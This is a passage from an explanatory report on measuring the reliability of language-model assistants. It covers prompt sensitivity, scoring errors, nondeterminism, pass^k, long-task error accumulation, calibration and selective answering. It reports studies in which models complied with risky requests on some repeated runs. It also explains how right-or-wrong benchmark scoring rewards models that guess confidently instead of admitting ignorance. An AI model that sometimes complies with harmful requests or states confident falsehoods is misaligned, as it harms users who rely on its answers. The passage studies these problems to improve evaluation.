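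The model's correctness changed at least once on more than a quarter of the questions. Rigid scoring can't explain this, because people marked the answers. Random word choice is also unlikely to explain it, since the models always picked the most probable next word. Average scores stayed steady because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's average accuracy barely changed when the judge scored the answers, yet its correctness changed on 14% of the sampled questions. A researcher comparing models can reasonably call that steady, but a customer who asks one of the affected questions may get a wrong answer because of a harmless edit to the company's instructions.

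### What better scoring repairs

A more recent audit shows how large a scoring error can be. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small open models to reason step by step before answering ARC-Challenge questions, but kept a scorer that looked for an option letter at the start of the answer. Because most answers now began with words such as "The" or "Let", average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%, worse than guessing among four options.

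They then rescored the same answers in two ways. Using software that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is" brought average accuracy back to 76%. Having each model add a single letter after its reasoning brought average accuracy to 81%, slightly above the average for the other prompts. Nearly all of the collapse was therefore due to the scorer. The search software still failed on some answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, which sometimes repeated an option letter many times, so a more flexible scorer needs checking too.

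Results still differed widely among the other four prompts, which varied in phrasing, instruction order, examples and framing. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the best and worst prompts differed by 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini, 50 for Mistral 7B and 92 for a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models were not consistently steadier, although ten models between 1 and 8 billion parameters are too few to reveal a modest trend.

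Some of these differences may also be scoring errors, because Karmakar and Chatterjee applied their repairs only to the step-by-step prompt. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is especially doubtful. Its developers trained it to reason at length, but the scorer normally allowed only 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, for an answer. One of the prompts also left out the explicit instruction, so the kind of answer expected may have been unclear. A difference of 92 points is a good reason to read the answers before attributing it to the model.

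Janeiro and colleagues found a different scoring problem, caused by the wording of the answer options. Some benchmarks calculate the probability a model assigns to each option's text and count the most probable option as its answer. Unusual wording may then make a correct option less probable than a wrong one. To separate wording from knowledge, they trained pairs of models on the same content, one in English and the other in a Spanish translation. When each model took MMLU in its own language, the English models scored 2.7 to 3.8 points higher.

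Their method, ParaEval, adds up to five paraphrases to each option and scores the option by the most probable version. If aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is version j of option i and q is the question, the model's answer is the option with the largest value of

maxⱼ log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q).

The gap on MMLU fell to about half a point. The method also reduced gaps between two English models, one of which was trained on text translated into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, the gap fell from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, one model's 4.4-point lead became a 1.3-point lead for the other. That remaining gap does not fit the paper's claim that the gaps fall below one point, but most of the original difference evidently came from wording.

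These results strengthen the case against rigid scoring, but they don't show that models are steady. ParaEval gives a model credit if it recognises the right answer in any of several wordings, which is a sensible way to measure knowledge but not steadiness. Janeiro and colleagues acknowledge that measuring robustness would require averaging results across the wordings instead of taking the best one.

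Scoring is also a less convincing explanation for the losses that Romanou and colleagues found with typing errors. The model is still supposed to answer a misspelt question with a letter, so there is no obvious reason for the form of its answer to change. Rescoring the full answers would show how much of the loss is real. Until someone does this, the 6.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 lost are better evidence of a real weakness than the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost to padding, which could well have affected how the model wrote its answer.

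The scorer should accept the answers that the finished product can use, so the most forgiving scorer isn't always the right choice. If the company's software reads only the first character of each answer, customers will experience the drop to 14%, but a judge that evaluates the full answer won't detect it. If the assistant's replies go directly to customers, the scorer should accept any clear wording of the right answer.

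### Sentences that should not matter

Most of these tests present questions on their own, but a real question may follow several messages or appear in a document about several people. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether an irrelevant sentence changes a model's answer. They had five open models choose a masculine or feminine pronoun for the blank in 360 sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". The sentence does not indicate the mechanic's gender.

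They then added a sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" or "his" car will be ready in the morning. The pronoun refers to the customer, so it still gives no information about the mechanic, but all five models tended to repeat that pronoun. Adding unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had a smaller effect, except on Llama 3.1 8B.

The extra sentence also changed what a test of bias would find. Without it, the choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. Adding it removed most of these correlations and made the customer's pronoun the best predictor of the answer in most models. An evaluator who used only isolated sentences might conclude that a model follows stereotypes about mechanics, then see quite different behaviour in a longer conversation.

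Simple repetition doesn't explain all of the effect. Kumar and colleagues used a statistical test that first allows the added sentence to make one pronoun more likely overall. The test then checks whether any fixed set of underlying preferences could still produce the observed pattern. If none could, the dependence on context is irreducible. This was true of between 19% and 52% of the 180 pairs of sentences, depending on the model:

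| Model | Pairs with irreducible dependence |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% |

An evaluator can't measure a model's bias on these pairs once and apply the same correction in every conversation. Even this result depends on the order of the options. GPT OSS 20B showed irreducible dependence in more than a quarter of pairs when the masculine pronoun came first, but in only 3% when the feminine pronoun did.

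Neither pronoun is wrong, so the percentages are not failure rates. The study also has no human comparison, and the previous pronoun might influence people too. All five models are fairly small, and four ran in a compressed form that may have affected their answers. On questions with a right answer, added material did much less damage to the stronger models that Romanou and colleagues tested, lowering scores by at most 1.6 points on average for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 for GPT-5. The billing company would still benefit from asking some of its test questions in the middle of real conversations, including ones that mention another person or another account, because a test with only isolated questions can't show whether the assistant confuses them.

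### Rewording medical questions

In medicine, where a changed answer could affect someone's treatment, the evidence is weaker than it should be. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on samples of 100 medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset, replacing medical terms with synonyms or changing the sentence structure. One model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original description but chose pulmonary oedema after the sentences were rearranged.

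The paper concludes that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed, but those figures appear to match its results for response rate. It defines response rate as the share of valid responses, and a valid response can still recommend the wrong drug.

There are other reasons to doubt the paper's results. Two of the medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are of an older type that fills in missing words and doesn't normally write answers, yet the paper reports that they followed formatting instructions about 97% of the time on the original questions. Some of the wording changes may also have altered the task. For example, one suggested replacement for "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) is "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

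Alkaeed also reviews earlier work, some of which is more informative. In a 2024 study by Bolton and colleagues, GPT-4 did just as well on biomedical questions after three characters were changed. Adding distracting sentences lowered LLaMA 2 7B's performance by 20% and Mistral's by 38%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. In 2025, Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4's performance fell by 2% to 3% when the answer options were reordered. All these models are old, so a hospital can use the results to choose what to test, but not to estimate how often a current model would change its advice.

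### Choosing tests for a new model and a new task

None of these studies includes a model released since mid-2026, and the newest commercial models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025. A newer model may be steadier, but these results give a deployer no basis for assuming that it is, or that it would show the same losses as an older model.

Results from one task are also an unreliable guide to how steady a model will be on another. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, Qwen 2.5 3B was one of the steadiest models on film reviews, with a difference of 3 percentage points between its best and worst prompts. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story, the difference was 61 points. Part of that difference may be a scoring error, but a company that had tested the model only on reviews would not have known to investigate.

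The published results can help a company decide what to test first. Typing errors are a good early choice because they are common in real messages and reduced the performance of every model in *Brittlebench*. A company should also keep the full answers from its tests so that it can score them again if the first scorer is faulty.

How much typing errors matter to the billing company depends on how much they raise the risk of a serious failure. Suppose a fifth of its customers' messages contain typing errors, and each of those messages is 6.5 percentage points more likely to end in a serious failure. The overall failure rate then rises by 1.3 points, more than half of the 2.5% that the company's claim allows. If each of those messages is only two points more likely to end in a serious failure, the overall rate rises by 0.4 points.

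The company can find its own figure by taking a random sample of real messages, having someone correct only the spelling, and grading the assistant's answers to both versions. If the assistant does clearly better on the corrected messages, an engineer can try adding a spelling correction step before the assistant reads them. If it does equally well on both, she can look for another cause of the failures.

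## Running the same task many times

The billing assistant may answer the same question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday, even when the customer's spelling is perfect. To detect this, the evaluator has to run the question several times, which many published evaluations don't do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which reports on 500 tasks run ten times each, argues that agent scores too often come from a single run and that papers rarely state the number of runs.

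### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable tokens:

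P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 84% and 16%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 60% and 40%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. An engineer can also make the random choices repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the random-number generator starts. Not every service offers these settings. Rabanser and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested didn't let users set the temperature.

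The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the answer should always be the same. One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

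Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the variation to changes in batch size, whereas many engineers had blamed the parallel parts of a chip for finishing their work in an unpredictable order. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, which slightly changes the results. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. The rest of the answer may then be different too.

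Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote parts of the server software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 texts were identical. However, in a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the new software took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

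A company that buys access to a developer's model usually can't change the server software, so it should expect some variation even at temperature zero. Removing the variation would make faults easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't make the answers more accurate. The same message would get the same wrong answer every time, and adding a comma could still change the answer.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

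Two measures describe what happens over repeated runs. Let pᵢ be the probability that a system succeeds on task i in a single run, and N the number of tasks. The probability of at least one success in k independent runs, averaged over the tasks, is

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ],

and the probability that all k runs succeed is

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢᵏ.

When k is 1, both equal accuracy. As k increases, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. Researchers use pass@k for programming tasks, where automatic tests can pick out a program that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work in which every attempt matters.

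Suppose again that two models each score 90% on 100 tasks. Model A always fails the same ten, while model B has a one in ten chance of failing each task on any run. Over five runs, A succeeds every time on 90 tasks. B's chance of succeeding all five times on a given task is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it succeeds every time on about 59 tasks. But B will almost certainly succeed at least once on all 100 tasks, while A will still succeed on only 90.

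The average score isn't enough to calculate pass^5. Raising 90% to the fifth power gives 59% for both models, which is wrong for A. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore calculates the measure for each task before averaging. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a *τ-bench* result in which GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single run and on 25% in every one of eight runs. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and failed often on others.

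Since nobody knows the true pᵢ, the evaluator has to estimate pass^k. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the unbiased estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If the assistant answers a question correctly in six of eight runs, there are 56 possible groups of three, of which 20 contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 20/56, or 36%.

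*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that raising the observed success rate to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average. This method is simpler and would give (6/8)³, or 42%, here. If a task has a true success rate of 50%, its pass^2 is 25%. An evaluator who runs it twice will see two successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time, and none a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed success rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. The unbiased formula gives 1, 0 and 0, for a weighted average of 25%.

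The formula requires at least k independent runs of each task. For the billing assistant, this means starting a new session and restoring the customer's account before each run. If a complaint recorded in the first run is still in the account when the second begins, the second run is a different task. The evaluator also has to decide how to count runs that end in a technical error. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, counts them as failures. This suits a deployer, because the customer gets no answer whatever caused the error.

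The choice between the two measures can change which model looks better. *Bank-World* (2026) ran each of 25 banking tasks eight times with a Gemini model and an Opus model. Opus completed six tasks in all eight runs, while Gemini completed none that consistently. But Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once, and Opus completed 17. The difference between 19 and 17 may be due to chance, but the difference between six and none is less likely to be.

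### Which of the two models to choose

If each customer asks one question and acts on the answer, models A and B do equally badly, since each gives a wrong answer one time in ten. The billing company's claim about serious failures is about single conversations, so a high pass^5 would not help A meet it. Which model is better depends on what the company can do about the failures.

Model A is the better choice if its failures share a recognisable feature, because the company can then send those cases to staff. Its engineers will also find the cause of A's failures more easily. If a task that always failed succeeds after they change the instructions, they know at once that the change worked, whereas with B they would need many runs to detect an improvement. A is also better when one particular task has to work every time. If producing a nightly report is among A's 90 good tasks, A will produce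 it 30 nights in a row, but B has only a 4% chance of doing so.

Model B may be better if nobody can recognise the cases that A fails, because repeating a question helps only with B. Running each question three times and using the answer that occurs at least twice reduces B's failure rate from 10% to about 2.8%, but A's stays at 10%. This triples the cost and works only if software can tell when two answers agree.

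### Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

Most real systems fall somewhere between A and B. Rabanser and colleagues measure where with outcome consistency. For a task that succeeds in a share p of its runs, the score is

(2p − 1)²,

and the system's overall score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task that always fails, because (2 × 0 − 1)² is also 1. The lowest score, 0, goes to a task that succeeds half the time. If an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three of five runs and refuses it in the other two, the score is 0.04. Two customers with identical claims could then get opposite decisions, which could damage the airline's reputation and create legal risk.

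| Model | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always fails the same ten tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| B: fails each task one time in ten | 90% | over 99.9% | 59% | 0.64 |
| C: fails every task every time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Model C is useless but has perfect outcome consistency, because the measure is designed to separate consistency from accuracy. As a result, an improvement can lower the score. If an update makes a model succeed half the time on a task it always failed before, its score for that task drops from 1 to 0. Deployers should therefore read outcome consistency alongside accuracy, or use pass^k, which never falls when the success rate on a task rises.

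The score also depends on the number of runs. With K runs, its expected value is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

With a single run, every task either always succeeds or always fails, so the score is always 1. With five runs, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, model B would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. Two systems' scores on this measure are comparable only if the evaluator ran each task the same number of times on both.

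A system that succeeds every time can still vary in ways that matter to a deployer. Rabanser and colleagues describe a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. They score this variation in resource use separately, along with variation in the actions an agent takes and their order. An accurate agent may be hard to budget for if its resource use varies this much, and hard to audit if it does the job differently each time.

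### Safety prompts run up to 100 times

Repeating a prompt can reveal failures that occur only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that checks whether models respond safely to risky requests. Broadwater first ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, to imitate an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. The prompts stayed fixed, whereas an attacker would change them after each refusal.

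Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. For some prompts, a model refused on some runs and complied on others under the same settings. In a preliminary test with a small Gemma model, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the failure rate only from 7.6% to 5.5%.

It is less clear that repetition separated the models. One of the four already stood out after three runs, with a failure rate of 31.9%, compared with 7% to 11% for the others. The benchmark score also gives half a mark for a refusal or partial compliance, while the failure rate has no half marks, so two models could have similar scores but different failure rates no matter how many times the evaluator ran the prompts.

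A small number of runs gives a less precise estimate of the average failure rate than a large number, but not a systematically lower one, contrary to another of Broadwater's claims. However, three runs often fail to show which prompts are unstable. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will produce no failures in three runs about 86% of the time, but in 100 runs less than 1% of the time. In Broadwater's three-run test, 82% of the combinations of model and prompt produced no failures, and the test could not show how many of them were safe.

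The same applies to harmless questions. If 2,000 customers a month ask how to dispute a charge and the assistant gets it wrong 5% of the time, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer. The company can't afford to run every question 100 times, but it could do so for the few that are very common or where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

### How errors accumulate over long tasks

The risk of failure accumulates over the steps of a single run, so an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most of its long tasks. If an agent has to complete 100 steps correctly and each has an independent 99% chance of success, its chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

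The formula assumes that every mistake is fatal, but agents can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. If e is the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the agent repairs, the chance of completing n steps becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

An agent that repairs half its errors completes the 100-step task about 61% of the time, and one that repairs 90% of them completes it about 90% of the time. To predict success on a long task, the deployer therefore needs to know both the agent's per-step accuracy and how often it repairs its errors.

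Khanal and colleagues measured the effect of task length with ten open models. The 396 tasks covered programming, web research and document processing, and the researchers sorted them by how long a person would need. They ran each task three times with each of two scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools, for a total of 23,392 runs. This table gives the results for the simpler scaffold. The last two columns show the average partial credit, where 1 means that the agent completed every part of the task:

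| Time a person would need | Tasks completed | Partial credit, programming | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Programming results got much worse on longer tasks, but document processing results hardly changed. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls, so they aren't long for an agent. A deployer who wants to predict how well an agent will do should count the steps it has to take, not the hours it would save. Part of the decline may also come from the test's limits on steps and text, because runs on longer tasks were more likely to reach those limits and be stopped.

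Some models' results on short tasks were a poor predictor of their results on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B each completed about 75% of the shortest tasks, but Llama completed 54.5% of the longest and Qwen 34.3%. The second scaffold, which let the agent keep notes, didn't clearly improve any model's results on long tasks and made six models' results worse. All these models are now behind the leading ones. The research group METR tracks the length of task that models can complete half the time, and that length has grown quickly.

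Khanal and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that success falls faster than simple compounding predicts as tasks get longer. They treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as equivalent to four short ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of these longer tasks, but it completed only 22.2%. Eight of the ten models did better than this rule predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 84.8% of the longer tasks against a prediction of 74%.

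They attribute the extra losses to errors that tend to occur together, because an agent that has gone wrong often stays wrong. But for a given number of errors, clustering alone makes more runs succeed. Imagine 100 runs of 100 steps each, with 100 errors in total. If the errors fall at random, about 37 runs will have none, but if they all fall in the same ten runs, 90 will have none. Success falls faster than simple compounding predicts only if steps become more error-prone as the run or the task gets longer.

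In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) looked for such a change within runs. The study covered nine models and 10,664 runs of artificial tasks, such as keeping track of several account balances. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it.

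Accuracy may have fallen because earlier errors carried forward, rather than because the agents got worse at each new step. Once an account balance is wrong, every later balance calculated from it will also be wrong, even if the agent does the new arithmetic correctly. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could correct the balance after each error and check whether accuracy still declines.

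The decline in completed tasks could be abrupt. In one test, the agent had to follow a chain of links that it could discover only one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links and 87% of the time with eight, but 13% of the time with 16. A company that tested it only on short chains would have missed this drop. The tasks are artificial and most of the models are small or old, so these percentages don't predict how a current agent would do in a real job. Mittal also projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%, so those projections are unreliable.

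Mittal found that cutting back the history the agent could see, which companies often do to save money, made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Mittal also recommends checking intermediate steps wherever there is a simple way to do so. If the billing agent has to calculate a refund, write to the customer and update the account, software can check the amount before the agent does anything else. This does the same job as the agent's own error recovery, but works even if the agent doesn't notice its mistake.

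### When variation is useful

A company might reasonably want some of its systems to give varied outputs. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time, even though it would score high on consistency. *Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and argues against making models deterministic. Neither argument is a good reason to tolerate variation in the amount of a late fee. A company that uses one model for both advertising slogans and bills can let the wording of the slogans vary, while requiring every slogan to be lawful and true, and test the bills separately for consistency.

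Variation is also useful when something can check the answers. If a programmer has tests that accept only working code, a model that succeeds one time in ten may be good enough, because she can keep running it until a program passes. Pass@k is the right measure here. But the results depend on the quality of the check. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer and also 20% of wrong ones, and the system keeps trying until an answer is accepted. With a model that is right 90% of the time, about 2% of the accepted answers will be wrong. With a model that is right 10% of the time, 64% will be wrong, and allowing more attempts won't reduce that share.

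Retrying also works only if a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer can delete a program that doesn't work, but an agent that sends a refund to the wrong customer can't undo the mistake by trying again.

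## Whether a model signals its own errors

People can retry a task or correct an answer only if they have some sign that it may be wrong. Suppose one billing assistant can't handle 5% of conversations but passes all of them to staff, while another mishandles only 2% but gives no sign of it. If a right answer saves the company $5 and a wrong one costs it $500, as before, the first assistant saves $4,750 over 1,000 conversations and the second loses $5,100. Even if the first also passed on 100 conversations it could have handled, it would still save $4,250.

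According to Rabanser and colleagues, engineers in aviation and nuclear power work out in advance how a system can fail, and often have it switch to a safe mode when uncertainty passes a set limit. A company can do the same with a language model only if some signal separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Where a signal can come from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, usually after it has answered, but the reply isn't always usable. Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence figure from only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies about film reviews when they used one wording of the prompt. With three other wordings, the model gave a figure at least 80% of the time in 12 of 15 tests.

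Another signal is the probability the model assigned to the tokens it chose. This takes little extra computation, but some developers don't reveal these probabilities, and evaluators turn them into a confidence score in different ways. Suppose a model has to answer A or B, and it gives 6% to "A", 2% to "B" and the other 92% to words such as "The" that might begin a sentence. Its confidence in A is 6% if the evaluator uses the raw probability, but 75% if she counts only the two valid answers. In one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, switching between these definitions changed the measured gap between confidence and accuracy from 89 percentage points to 7. Janeiro and colleagues found that the probabilities also depend on the wording of the answer.

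An evaluator can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. A user who saw only one date might have believed it, but the disagreement shows that the model was guessing. Like taking a majority vote, asking repeatedly multiplies the computation required and misses errors that the model makes every time.

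Finally, the model can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Customers understand a refusal without explanation. However, a refusal is binary, so it doesn't let the company decide how cautious to be, as a confidence score does.

### Measuring how good a confidence score is

Let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Three measures are common.

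Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The evaluator sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%. If bin b contains n_b answers with average confidence c̄_b and accuracy ȳ_b, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

Discrimination is the ability of the score to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one. If W is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, T the number of ties, n₁ the number of right answers and n₀ the number of wrong ones, then

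AUROC = (W + T/2) / (n₁ × n₀).

A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random scores would give on average.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 minus the calibration error and 1 minus the Brier score, so higher numbers are better on all three of their measures.

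Suppose model A states a confidence of 80% for every answer and gets 80 of 100 right. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the calibration error is 0. All 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, and each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 800/1,600, or 0.5. The 80 right answers each add 0.2² to the Brier total and the 20 wrong ones each add 0.8², which makes 16 in all and a score of 0.16. Despite the perfect calibration, a company that can check only 20 answers can't use the stated confidence to choose which ones, because it is the same for every answer.

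Two other models also answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model B gives a confidence of 95% for 80 answers, 76 of which are right, and 20% for the other 20, four of which are right. Model C gives 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one.

| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found by checking the 20 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | About 4, since the choice is random |
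| B | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 16 |
| C | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 20 |

Model C has the worst calibration error and Brier score, but it would help the company most, because staff could find every error by checking the answers with confidence below 99%. But a customer who saw "98%" next to a wrong answer would be badly misled. Discrimination therefore matters most when software uses the confidence score to sort answers, and calibration when people read the score themselves.

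How ties are counted can change the AUROC a great deal. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so model A would score 0, the same as a model that was always more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Ties are common when a model keeps giving the same few confidence figures, so evaluators should check how their software counts them.

A model with a low calibration error can still make many mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero. They would often prefer such a model to withhold its answers, because some users ignore warnings of low confidence.

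Mistakes in the answer key can make a model look overconfident. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Calibration improved noticeably, since agents were no longer marked wrong when they were confident and correct.

### Answering some questions and passing on the rest

If a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones well, a company can use selective answering, in which the assistant answers when confidence is high and a person handles the rest. The company first runs the assistant on a random sample of conversations, records a confidence score for each, and has someone mark the answers. For each possible confidence threshold, it then calculates the share of conversations the assistant would answer and the error rate among those. Finally, it picks a threshold and measures the error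 rate again on a fresh sample, because the threshold may have looked best on the first sample partly by luck.

Here are made-up results for 1,000 conversations. A right answer saves $5, a wrong one costs $100, and a conversation that goes to staff costs the same as it would have without the assistant.

| Lowest confidence answered | Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among those answered | Value to the company |
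|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | −$5,500 |
| 70% | 85% | 40 | 4.7% | $50 |
| 85% | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | $1,925 |
| 95% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | $1,975 |

Plotting the error rate against the share of conversations answered gives a curve that falls as the assistant answers less. If the score did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, as with model A, the curve would be flat. The company would then pay staff to handle half the conversations and still have the same error rate in the other half.

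The error rate among the answers added by lowering the threshold is a better guide to where to set it than the overall error rate. By the earlier formula, an answer is worth giving if its chance of being wrong is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 85% adds 200 answers, of which ten are wrong. That 5% error rate loses the company $50, even though the overall rate at the 85% threshold is only 2.1%. Ten errors are too few to distinguish 5% from 4.8%, so either threshold would be reasonable. Lowering the threshold further is more clearly a mistake, because 25 of the next 150 answers are wrong.

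### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Selective answering would be easier if models declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks discourages this.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) traces many false answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that after this stage a model's error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess with even a 1% chance of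 being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, and so may select models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score that answer lower than a fair one containing factual errors.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

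| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the models were told that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

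Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. By the earlier break-even formula, with a gain of 1, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the benchmark should set

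L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for 75%, which doesn't fit its own formula.) For the billing company, a wrong answer costs 20 times what a right one saves, so L is 20 and the assistant should answer only when it has at least a 95% chance of being right.

Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also suggest telling the model the penalty and rescoring well-known benchmarks this way instead of creating separate tests for false answers. A model that handles the penalties well will answer more questions when the penalty is small and fewer when it is large.

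To try this out, they gave SimpleQA to four models, with and without a simple check. In the check, the model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent, and declines if they aren't. This table gives the average score per question:

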